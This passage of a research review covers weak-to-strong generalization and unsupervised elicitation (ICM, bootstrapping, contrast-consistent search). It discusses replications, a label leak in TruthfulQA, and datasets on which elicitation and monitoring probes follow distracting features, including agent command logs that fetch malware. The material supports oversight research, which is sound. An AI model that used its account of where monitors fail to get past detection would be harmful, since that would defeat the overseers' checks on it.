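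The probes trained for 20 passes through the data with one version of DINO and for 5 with the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Training and testing used all 50,000 images, which left none for choosing the number of passes. If the team chose it by test score, that selection inflated the results somewhat, though probably not enough to account for gains this large.

The linear probes may also have helped, because a probe on frozen features has limited freedom and can't learn AlexNet's particular mistakes as thoroughly as a fully fine-tuned model could. The experiment therefore removes pretraining leakage but leaves imitation fairly easy to avoid. It also has no zero-shot baseline, since DINO can't follow a prompt. A fair alternative would be a probe trained on a few true labels per category, which would show whether 40,000 weak labels train a better probe than a small number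 of correct ones.

### Replication with open models

Outsiders couldn't reproduce the main results exactly, because the GPT-4 family and the ChatGPT preference data were private, but OpenAI did release code for running similar experiments with public models. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a tutorial for beginners, reports one run. GPT-2 scored 65.0%, the larger GPT-2-medium scored 69.9% when trained on true labels, and GPT-2-medium scored 65.5% when trained on GPT-2's labels, for a PGR of 0.10. But a second copy of GPT-2 trained on the first one's labels scored 65.2%, so using a stronger student added only 0.3 percentage points, which is too small a difference in a single run to show that the stronger student helped.

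EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, carried out a much more thorough replication. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The researchers divided each dataset into four parts, for training the supervisor, training the student, deciding when to stop training, and testing. They gave the student only weak labels in the second and third parts, so the stopping rule used no ground truth. They also scored the models by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold between yes and no.

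The replication tested 25 datasets, including all 22 from the original study. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive on all 21 datasets where a difference could be measured. On the other four, every model had an AUC above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or private data, or on stopping training when performance on the ground-truth labels peaks.

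Three of the four excluded datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, and the fourth is OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. A model with half a billion parameters answered these questions almost perfectly, which is surprising. The way the questions were prepared may have given away the answers, but EleutherAI offers no explanation. Excluding the datasets was the right decision in any case, but if there was a leak in the preparation, it would be worth checking whether it affected any of the other 21.

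The replication shares some limits with the original. It reused the same public datasets, which may well have been in Llama 3's pretraining data, so it can't rule out leakage. It reports no zero-shot scores either, so it doesn't show whether training on weak labels improved on what Llama 3 could already do.

None of the additional methods reliably increased the gain. The researchers had the student relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of itself, and they tested three changes to the training loss. They also used simple classifiers on Llama's activations to make predictions, remove suspicious labels or replace them. They varied the classifiers' settings and compared the results with the true labels, but found none that clearly worked better. Access to the true labels normally makes a method look better than it is, so a failure despite that access is fairly convincing, at least for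 models of this size.

The confidence loss came closest to success, beating plain training on 16 of 21 datasets. EleutherAI used two tests that consider the size of each difference as well as its direction, and got p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, neither significant at the usual 0.05 level. Counting only the wins would have made the result look significant, because 16 or more wins would occur only about 1.3% of the time if each dataset were a coin toss. This discrepancy suggests that the losses were large compared with many of the wins.

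The replication's finding of little effect does not contradict the original claim about the confidence loss. By EleutherAI's rough estimate of GPT-4's size, the pair of models it tested falls in a range where the original study also found little effect. The rise from 0.25 to nearly 0.8 came with a much larger student, which the replication did not test.

The researchers suggest that plain weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That is possible, but their results would look much the same if the added methods were not very good. They also argue, with better support, that because results varied so much between datasets, anyone relying on weak-to-strong generalization would have to check it against something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. The overseer of a superhuman model would therefore still need some ground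 truth, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When a student can win without leakage

In a mathematical model of learning, the researcher specifies exactly what the student sees, so there is no room for a hidden leak. A theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applies to a student that predicts numbers and trains to minimize its average squared difference from the supervisor's predictions. They call this remaining difference the misfit, and they proved that

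student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared differences from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof treats each way of making predictions as a point, with squared distance measuring how much two of them disagree. The student can reach only some of these points, including the truth. Training takes the student to the reachable point nearest to the supervisor. From there, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. By the same reasoning as Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the student's squared distances to each. Rearranging this gives the inequality.

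The argument requires that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when training changes only the last layer of a network. The argument also requires that the student be able to learn the true function, so pretraining must already have made the task simple. Charikar and colleagues extended the result to students that can only approximate the true function and that see a limited number of examples, though this adds some error.

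An overseer can measure misfit, the student's disagreement with its supervisor, without true labels. But misfit guarantees an improvement only if the student can represent the true function, which the overseer can't check. The disagreement may also come from the student's own mistakes. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing among several supervisors by subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error, but calculating that error requires true labels.

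The theorem does not guarantee any improvement when the student can copy its supervisor exactly, because the misfit is then zero. This agrees with the experiment in which the questions contained the supervisor's verdict. But a student that can copy its supervisor can still outperform it. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a student that can represent its supervisor perfectly and fits every weak label it trains on. The supervisor is barely better than guessing. With too few weak labels, the student does no better than guessing, but with enough of them its error on new examples approaches zero.

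This works because the correct pattern is more prominent in the student's features than in the supervisor's. Each weak label carries a little information about that pattern, and the information adds up over many examples. The label errors spread across a huge number of unimportant features, where they do little harm to predictions on new cases. This result doesn't conflict with the previous theorem, because the basic version of that theorem assumes unlimited data, while here the student has many more features than examples. Wu and Sahai also found conditions under which the strong model would fail if it trained directly on the few true labels given to the supervisor. Their proof covers simple linear classifiers with idealized data, so it shows that such a case is possible but doesn't establish that language models are an example.

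Theory also reproduces the rise and fall in accuracy during training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small neural network supervised by a linear one. When data were plentiful, the student corrected many of its supervisor's errors early on, but further training could make the student worse. When data were scarce, overfitting was harmless or harmful depending on the number of examples. The best point to stop training may therefore be a real feature of weak supervision, even if finding it exactly requires true labels.

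These results mostly assume that the student already has good features. Yao and colleagues tried to explain where those features come from by treating pretraining as a warm start. In their model, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. The pretraining data contain no demonstrations of the task, so pretraining leakage in the original sense cannot occur. If the direction found in pretraining is close enough to the correct one, later training tends to pull the student towards the correct direction despite the errors in its labels. A random starting direction in a space with very many dimensions is almost certainly at nearly a right angle to the correct one, and from there the noise in training overwhelms the signal.

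Apart from a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, they bound the student's squared distance from the truth after T steps by

wᵀ × D₀ + (1 − wᵀ) × D∞

where w is slightly less than 1, D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the favourable region and D∞ is a lower final limit. As training continues, the weight shifts from the first to the second. Part of D∞ comes from the size of the training steps, and part grows with the square of a quantity that measures the supervisor's bias. Doubling that quantity makes this second part four times as large, so a good warm start doesn't remove the need for a reasonably good supervisor.

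The proof covers fewer cases than the description of pretraining as an "essential prerequisite" suggests. It limits how far the student can end up from the truth, so it guarantees that the student will beat only supervisors that are farther away than that limit. For three example networks, the guaranteed region extends between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the truth, although simulations succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees. The main pattern in the pretraining data must also match the task, which is plausible for helpfulness or sentiment, since both are common in human writing, but much less certain for a judgment that no human can make.

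The tests on pretraining snapshots, described earlier, fit the theory fairly well. In one of the two model families, the early failures lasted for roughly the first 15 of 154 snapshots. On the harmlessness task, a linear probe's accuracy at reading the concept from a snapshot explained about 90% of the variation in the student's later score. Both quantities rise during pretraining, so some correlation was likely even if neither caused the other. But probe accuracy predicted success better than pretraining loss, which also improves steadily, so general progress in pretraining is probably not the whole explanation.

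## A replication of the claim that human labels can be dispensed with

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a self-labelling method that Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, uses no outside labels, whereas weak-to-strong experiments still give the student some. Wen and colleagues reported that a pretrained model trained on its own labels did as well as a copy trained on true labels, and better than one trained on ordinary human labels. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a follow-up in which much simpler methods achieved most of the same improvement. They also found that true labels had leaked into ICM on one of the three main benchmarks, and two attempts to rerun the original code failed.

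### How ICM chooses labels

ICM works on yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a proposed solution to a mathematics problem is correct. It searches for a set of labels that fit together, and it scores each set by

score = α × P − I

P is mutual predictability. For each example, ICM prompts the pretrained model with all the other examples and their labels and records the probability it gives to this example's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as two solutions to one problem that are both labeled "true" although their final answers differ. Wen and colleagues start with the weight α at 50 and sometimes lower it to speed up the search.

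A high P suggests that the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises, which might be correctness. But P is also high if every label is "true", because each label is then easy to predict from the rest. The search therefore needs a rule against contradictions. It runs as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions between them.
2. Draw another example and give it whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the existing ones. The draw favours unlabelled examples that could contradict a labelled one, such as another answer to the same question.
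3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination of the two and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher. If the score fell by Δ, keep the set anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. Then return to step 2.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a new label lowers the score unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. A label with a probability of 90% lowers the score by 50 × 0.105, or about 5.3. If nothing else changes, ICM would keep that label 59% of the time at the first step and about 5% of the time at the hundredth. The search can therefore move away from a bad start early on, and it can also revisit and change old labels.

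Contradictions lower the score very little by comparison. Each contradictory pair subtracts 2, about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 80% to 77%. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added the repair in step 3. The search uses no true labels, provided that the rule for spotting contradictions doesn't use any.

### The reported results

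On the three main benchmarks, the model judged whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct (GSM8K), whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception was true (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). Each training set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Zero-shot, the pretrained Llama models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, little better than guessing. After fine-tuning on ICM's labels, they matched models fine-tuned on true labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and on Alpaca they beat a model trained on human labels.

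The Alpaca result is more modest than it sounds, because human judgment was still the ground truth. Each training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four. ICM therefore predicted the opinion of a small group better than training on individual opinions did.

The blog-post task described earlier was meant to show an ability beyond human level, and ICM scored 80% on it while human annotators scored 60%. For a human-supervised baseline, Wen and colleagues put 48 human-labelled examples in the model's prompt, but only 53.8% of those labels were correct, which is barely better than chance.

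They then trained a chat assistant. They used ICM to label 6,000 examples from the preference data behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained a first reward model on those examples, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, and trained a final reward model on the result. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, against 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. An assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model, as judged by another of Anthropic's own reward models. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of comparisons against the same human-supervised assistant, so the assistant that ICM beat was far from the best that human supervision could produce.

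A revised version of the paper includes a comparison less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 training pairs, ICM slightly outperformed human labels for reward models built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did worse on average for those built on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two hard parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues explain that an unsupervised method is limited to knowledge already in the model, but they still expect it to outperform human labels once models have broad superhuman abilities.

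### Simpler methods

Shrivastava and colleagues did their work partly through a fellowship at Anthropic, where most of the original team worked, so the follow-up is hard to dismiss as a rival's attack. They wanted to know which parts of ICM produced its results, and used the parts to build methods that needed little compute.

The easiest of these to run is the random-label prompt described earlier, with half of the examples marked true and half false. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of what it achieved with correctly labelled ones. Four such examples added about 13 points on TruthfulQA and about 10 on GSM8K, where they took the model to about 61%. On GSM8K, 16 correctly labelled examples added about 17 points, taking it to about 68%.

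Another method, bootstrapping, prompts the model with its own predictions. The model first labels some examples zero-shot. Eight of these at a time go into prompts for labelling new examples, and the newly labelled examples then go into prompts with 128 examples. Consistent bootstrapping also fixes contradictions between the labels after each round. On GSM8K, for example, it labels the solution the model is most confident in as true, does the same for any others that reach the same answer, and labels the rest false.

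| Source of labels | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% to 93% | 62% to 96% |
| Consistent bootstrapping | 83% to 100% | 91% to 99% |

The ranges cover the three main benchmarks. For prompting, the gap is the difference between the zero-shot score and the score with many correctly labelled examples. For fine-tuning, it is the difference between the scores of the untrained model and a model trained on true labels. In the fine-tuning column, "random" means that the model trained on predictions it had made from randomly labelled prompts, not on the random labels themselves.

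ICM also begins with a handful of random labels, so some of its reported gain over zero-shot would have appeared before the search found anything. The result also weakens Wen and colleagues' argument that the Llama models had probably not memorized the benchmarks because their zero-shot scores were close to guessing. A model that gains 10 points from meaningless labels was scoring low for some reason other than ignorance, and that same reason could have hidden memorized answers. Their better argument is that Llama models, unlike Qwen models, gain little from training on random rewards.

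The two teams disagree about why ICM works. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part and treat the consistency rule mainly as protection against collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues never calculated mutual predictability, and credit bootstrapping and consistency instead. Fine-tuning on the model's zero-shot predictions, with only their contradictions repaired, almost matched fine-tuning on true labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, though not on TruthfulQA.

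In comments on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, one researcher reported trying a version of ICM with probes and getting a PGR of about 100% on standard datasets. After mentoring the follow-up, the researcher became "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". An older method, contrast-consistent search, had done about as well. It looks for a direction in the model's activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Another person replicating ICM agreed that consistency seemed to matter much more than mutual predictability.

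Bootstrapping may still depend on mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label is the one that the model finds most probable given earlier labels, which tends to make the whole set easier to predict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, whose authors include one member of each team, treats ICM and bootstrapping as close relatives that approximately maximize the same quantity. If that theory is right, the two methods should get similar scores. In that case, the follow-up shows that ICM's compute-intensive search is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the explanation for why ICM works is wrong.

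The match with true labels also depended on small training sets, since only true labels benefited much from the increase to about 30,000 examples described earlier. With some of the simpler methods, accuracy fell to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Generating one fixed set of labels prevented this collapse but brought no improvement over the small training set. If a method had closed 95% of a 20-point gap, a ten-point rise in accuracy with true labels would reduce that share to 63%. Nobody has tested ICM itself at this size, and it may do better, but the revised results with Claude 4 Sonnet also suggest that a strong model can learn something from good human labels that it can't learn from its own.

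### The leak in TruthfulQA

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues for Anthropic's alignment blog, describes the consistency rule for TruthfulQA as a ban on marking two different answers to the same question correct. A person could apply that rule without knowing any of the answers. But Shrivastava and colleagues pointed out that the rule used in the experiments came from the true labels. It required two answers to receive the same predicted label if their true labels matched, and opposite predicted labels if their true labels differed.

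The earlier example, in which four cities are all false answers to the same question, shows how much this leaks about the labels. Four answers can be labeled true or false in 16 ways. The rule in the summary allows five of these, since either none of the answers is true or exactly one is. The rule built from the true labels allows only two, in which the answers are all true or all false.

If the list also contains a correct answer, it must get the opposite label from the four false ones, so one confident judgment decides the whole question, however many answers there are.

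The leak could help even if the model favored no answer about any of the cities. Four answers that are all labeled true in a prompt contradict one another, which may lower the model's confidence in those labels. That set of labels would then score worse on mutual predictability than the only alternative, which is the correct set.

This could raise accuracy. Suppose the model judges 70% of individual answers correctly, but is right about the answer it is most confident in for 90% of questions. If that answer determines the others, about 90% of the labels will be correct. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the effect by rerunning ICM with the rule as described. The leak affects only the training labels, so it can raise the test score only by making those labels more accurate.

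The evidence conflicts on how much the leak mattered. In the original ablations, removing the consistency term made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, which suggests that the leak contributed little. *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a small reimplementation on GitHub by mychiffonn, left out the step that repairs contradictions and got between 56% and 60% on 100 TruthfulQA examples, no better than the original zero-shot score. But it used different models, and with 100 examples the margin of error is about ten points either way.

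Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaky rule to compare their results with the original ones, and they warn that leakage may have inflated the results of their own consistent methods on TruthfulQA. Their random-label prompts don't use the rule at all. The GSM8K rule compares final answers, and the Alpaca rule only requires that if reply A is better than B, then B is not better than A, so neither rule needs true labels.

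### Trouble with the original code

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the official ICM code on Alpaca and the blog-post task. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, before ICM had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings matched those in the paper, and other researchers told the follow-up team about similar problems.

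The prompts in the original code ended with a space, which may have lowered the scores. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the front of the word that follows it, so a separate space is rare in training data except before numbers. When given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot scores slightly and scores with random labels more.

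This error makes the two sets of results hard to compare. The published ICM scores may be too low, which would make the simpler methods look better by comparison than they should. Shrivastava and colleagues could not check this because they could not get ICM to run reliably with the corrected prompt. The published zero-shot scores may also be too low, which would make ICM's gain look bigger than it was.

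The zero-shot score matters most on the blog-post task, where the follow-up measured 75% rather than the published 65%. From that baseline, an elicitation method could be expected to add at most about three points, not fifteen, and bootstrapping with either consistency or confident predictions was enough to add them. Random labels lowered the model's score on this task, so the nearly random human labels in the original comparison probably did too, and beating them is weak evidence that ICM works. The model is still better than people at the task, but it may not need ICM to be.

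The amount of computation ICM needs is another obstacle to replication. Each time ICM considers a label, it must run the model once for every example it has already labelled, so the total grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs, and labelling 1,000 takes at least 500,000. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four high-end Nvidia chips, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours for 256 examples. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. The first version of the ICM paper reported that ICM needed two to three runs of the model per example. The revised version repeats the figures but calls them iterations, which is consistent with the follow-up's much higher estimate.

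Wen and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but their revised paper adds a faster variant of ICM for large datasets. The variant labels everything with the untrained model, settles contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction, and repeatedly trains on some of the labels to relabel the others. This is very close to consistent bootstrapping, except that it uses training where the follow-up used prompts.

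### What the follow-up refutes

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap to a few thousand true labels on datasets like Alpaca or GSM8K "is not a very high bar". Their evidence is strong. If random labels close more than half of the gap, a new method that closes all of it is much less impressive than it looks from its score. The original results are a false positive as evidence that ICM's search is unusually powerful, because a fair baseline removes most of the advantage.

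The broader finding holds up better. On GSM8K and Alpaca, a pretrained model can do about as well without human labels as with two thousand of them. The follow-up strengthens this finding, since it no longer depends on one slow and erratic algorithm. The finding does not extend to comparisons with 30,000 labels. The evidence from TruthfulQA is unreliable until someone repeats the experiment with a sound rule. Outsiders can't check the Claude results because the preference data are private.

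The success of simple methods is also a reason to doubt that they would work on superhuman tasks. Labels that follow a popular mistake can be perfectly consistent and easy to predict. The benchmarks contained few questions that invite such mistakes, and their training sets were roughly balanced between true and false examples, which suits methods that put equal numbers of each in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues later built harder datasets without these advantages.

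### ICM on moral judgments and opinions

Other teams have had more success with ICM on different data. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to moral questions with four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, ICM raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 67% to 96%. Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels, and sometimes better.

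These results are open to the same objection as the original ones. The baselines include zero-shot prompts and human labels, but not random labels or bootstrapping. One of the pretrained models started only slightly above chance on Norm Bank, so much of its gain may come from seeing the format of the task. The comparison with human labels is also uneven because, as Alizadeh and colleagues describe their baselines, the human-labelled runs started from chat models, while the ICM runs started from pretrained ones.

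Their test of social bias presents 8,094 statements that people of some group have, or should have, a certain human right, and counts how often the model fails to affirm them. The pretrained models failed in 12.0% of cases and ICM in 4.1%. If the expected answer is nearly always "true", a method that drifts towards giving every example the same label will do very well, and mutual predictability is known to reward uniform labels. A fair test would include statements that the model should reject.

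*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) provides better evidence for ICM, which Feng helped develop. The study used ICM to label survey questions with a pretrained model, then put the labelled questions in a chat model's prompt to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party. On questions from international surveys, accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with true labels. On American surveys, it was 81.9% and 81.0%. The two kinds of label also gave similar scores on two further datasets, one on preferred styles of reply and the other on politically sensitive questions.

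The team also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had errors scattered at random. These did about eight points worse than ICM's on both sets of surveys, and on the international set they were no better than zero-shot. The chat model already knew how to answer such questions, so examples of the format could teach it little. Random labels would presumably have done no better than these mostly correct ones, so ICM's gain must have come from the labels themselves.

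Wen and colleagues had found the same advantage over equally accurate labels on their own benchmarks. They suspect that the model would make ICM's mistakes anyway, so these mistakes don't confuse it the way random ones do. But labels from bootstrapping would share this property, and Mahbub and colleagues did not test them. Their experiment supports using coherent labels but doesn't show that ICM is needed to produce them.

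They used the default settings throughout but ran each search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring labels. An overseer could do this too, because the score requires no true labels. Using several starts might also prevent the collapse that the follow-up ran into if collapsed labels score lower, but nobody has reported checking whether they do. Even so, ICM was not reliable with every model. On the international surveys, only the largest of six models fully matched true labels, and the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with ICM's labels than zero-shot on three of the four datasets.

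## Tests on data without the usual favourable properties

Researchers can score an unsupervised method correctly and still overstate how well it works if the test questions are easier than the ones an overseer would face. Kapoor and Narayanan classify this as sampling bias. ICM's benchmarks may have had this problem, and the same doubt arose earlier about another unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search (CCS).

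### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model knows even when it gives false answers. (Burns later led the weak-to-strong experiments.) CCS trains a probe on the model's activations without using labels. The model reads each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS subtracts from each activation the average for all statements with the same ending. The probe then turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, and training minimizes the average of

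(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term, on the right, adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.05.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels, so it closed about a quarter of the gap between them. The researchers had balanced the labels in every dataset, and they adjusted the zero-shot predictions so that half of them were yes. This adjustment raised zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, but it relied on knowing the label balance, which an overseer normally wouldn't.

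The formula gives the same value if p⁺ and p⁻ swap places, so Burns, Ye and colleagues had to choose which of the probe's two groups to call true. Like Canavan and colleagues later, they picked the option with the higher test score. With 400 balanced test questions, a probe that guesses at random would then score about 52% on average, and a probe that was right only 30% of the time would appear to score 70%. The team also described a way to make this choice, in principle, without true labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" always makes a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in would be the false one.

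CCS rested on the idea that few features besides truth would satisfy its loss formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Its loss is zero, though its outputs don't depend on which answers are true. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find it, so the team also ran experiments.

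Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and used unsupervised methods to sort the reviews into positive and negative. Accuracy fell to about 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more natural version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Probes trained on true labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer. The researchers concede that the unsupervised probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

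In another test, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers on that topic, although they differed from the other half only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most. PCA ignores consistency, yet it generally made much the same predictions as CCS. The consistency term apparently had little effect, and CCS was finding whatever feature stood out most, which on the original datasets had often been the right answer.

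### Removing three favourable properties

Canavan and colleagues extended this criticism to a wider range of methods in February 2026. They argue that standard datasets make these methods look better than they are because no feature stands out more than truth, the classes are balanced, and every item has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each property. The methods could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The model answered without writing out any reasoning.

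The comparison included zero-shot prompts, random-label prompts, bootstrapping, CCS, PCA and a probe trained on the easy task of comparing the sizes of two numbers. It used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which is slower.

| Missing property | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth stands out most | Mathematics solutions, with a professor's randomly chosen opinion | Most methods lost over 10 points |
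| | The same, with odd punctuation instead | Most changed by less than 5 points |
| | The same, with a changed tense instead | Most changed by less than 2 points |
| | Political statements to check for accuracy | All methods except PCA ensembles followed political leaning more than accuracy |
| | Comments to check for sexual content | All methods except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as much or more |
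| Balanced classes | Only correct mathematics solutions in training | CCS and PCA did significantly worse |
| | Only incorrect solutions in training | CCS and PCA did as well or better |
| | Computer commands, 99% or 100% safe in training | No AUC above 0.75, except 0.87 for the easy-task probe on the larger model |
| Every item has an answer | Mathematics mixed with political opinions | No method was reliably less confident about the opinions |

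The political statements and online comments are the most worrying cases, because nobody had inserted a distraction and the prompt specified which feature to judge. The methods may have failed on political statements partly because the model didn't know which ones were accurate, since a model can often infer a statement's politics from its wording alone. Lack of knowledge can't explain the results with the professor's opinion, because the methods did better on the same problems without the opinion.

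Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm than punctuation or tense because it stands out more to the model. This is plausible, but they judge how much a feature stands out by the harm it does. Without a separate measure, an overseer could not use this explanation to predict which features will cause harm.

The results with unbalanced classes are harder to explain. If every solution in the training set is wrong, then every statement that calls a solution correct is false and every statement that calls one incorrect is true. Subtracting the average for each ending should therefore remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. But CCS and PCA did at least as well as on balanced data. They got worse when every solution was right, even though the same argument applies in both cases. Canavan and colleagues call the first result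 surprising and do not explain it.

The computer commands are closer to a real safety problem. Each example is a sequence of ten commands, mostly written by an AI agent, and in the malicious sequences the agent downloads and runs a dummy malware file. Scores were low even with balanced training data. The team's summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this to features such as answer length. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached an AUC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS could reach 0.75 with the smaller model on balanced data.

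This dataset also contains a clue that could have made the task easier. In 58% of the safe sequences, at least one command came from a weaker model that a security system had substituted for the agent, and no malicious sequence had such a command. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58% of the time and tie otherwise, for an AUC of 0.79. Only one method scored higher on the unbalanced data. There is no evidence that any method used the clue, but if one did, its ability to recognize malicious commands is even lower than its score suggests.

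For questions without answers, the team mixed school mathematics with political opinions, such as a claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and opinions scores in between. The team measured this by

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores

where the two kinds of item count equally in the total. If correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones −1 and all opinions 0, relative confidence is 100%. If half the opinions score 1 and half −1, it is 50%. A method that gives all the mathematics 1 and all the opinions −1 gets 0%, because it has only told the two subjects apart.

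Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, so its labels were consistent and confident on questions that have no correct answer. The ceiling methods had an advantage because their training labels marked the opinions as indeterminate, and an overseer couldn't provide those labels without knowing which questions are unanswerable.

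### Attempts at a remedy

Truth may be among the hundred most prominent features even if it isn't the first, so Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes. In one version, they flipped each new probe that disagreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled task. They also trained single probes on the CCS formula and the easy labels together, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant features.

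These methods sometimes helped. Only ensembles of PCA probes followed accuracy more than politics on the political statements, but they failed on the online comments, where bootstrapping did best. Choosing the right method for each dataset would therefore require true labels.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed a different fix. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, the last word, on the assumption that the next most prominent one is truth. Cluster-norm sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each one separately to remove other prominent differences unrelated to truth. When Canavan and colleagues tried cluster-norm with the professor's opinions, accuracy did not improve noticeably.

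They suggest that an overseer with unbalanced data could use zero-shot predictions as rough labels and resample the data to balance it. This would work poorly for rare cases. Suppose 1% of sequences are malicious and the rough labels are right 90% of the time for both malicious and harmless sequences. Only about 8% of the sequences labelled malicious would be malicious. If the overseer drew half the new training set from that group and half from the rest, about 4% of it would be malicious, which is more than 1% but far from balanced.

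### Training on easy tasks

Easy labels at least identify the feature a method should look for. Hase and colleagues found that easy training data gave most or all of the benefit of hard data, but they used very small training sets. The models saw 8 to 10 examples in a prompt or trained on 160, because the team had to keep enough hard questions for testing. A score of 100% therefore means that a few easy examples worked as well as equally few hard ones, and thousands of hard examples might have taught the model more.

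Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple examples in the right format and found that accuracy still depended on how difficult the examples were, so learning the format doesn't fully explain the result. Easy data helped less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions widened. On college science questions, the share of the benefit recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade training questions to 57% with third-grade ones. They acknowledge that the models may have memorized some test questions, and that the results may not extend to questions nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

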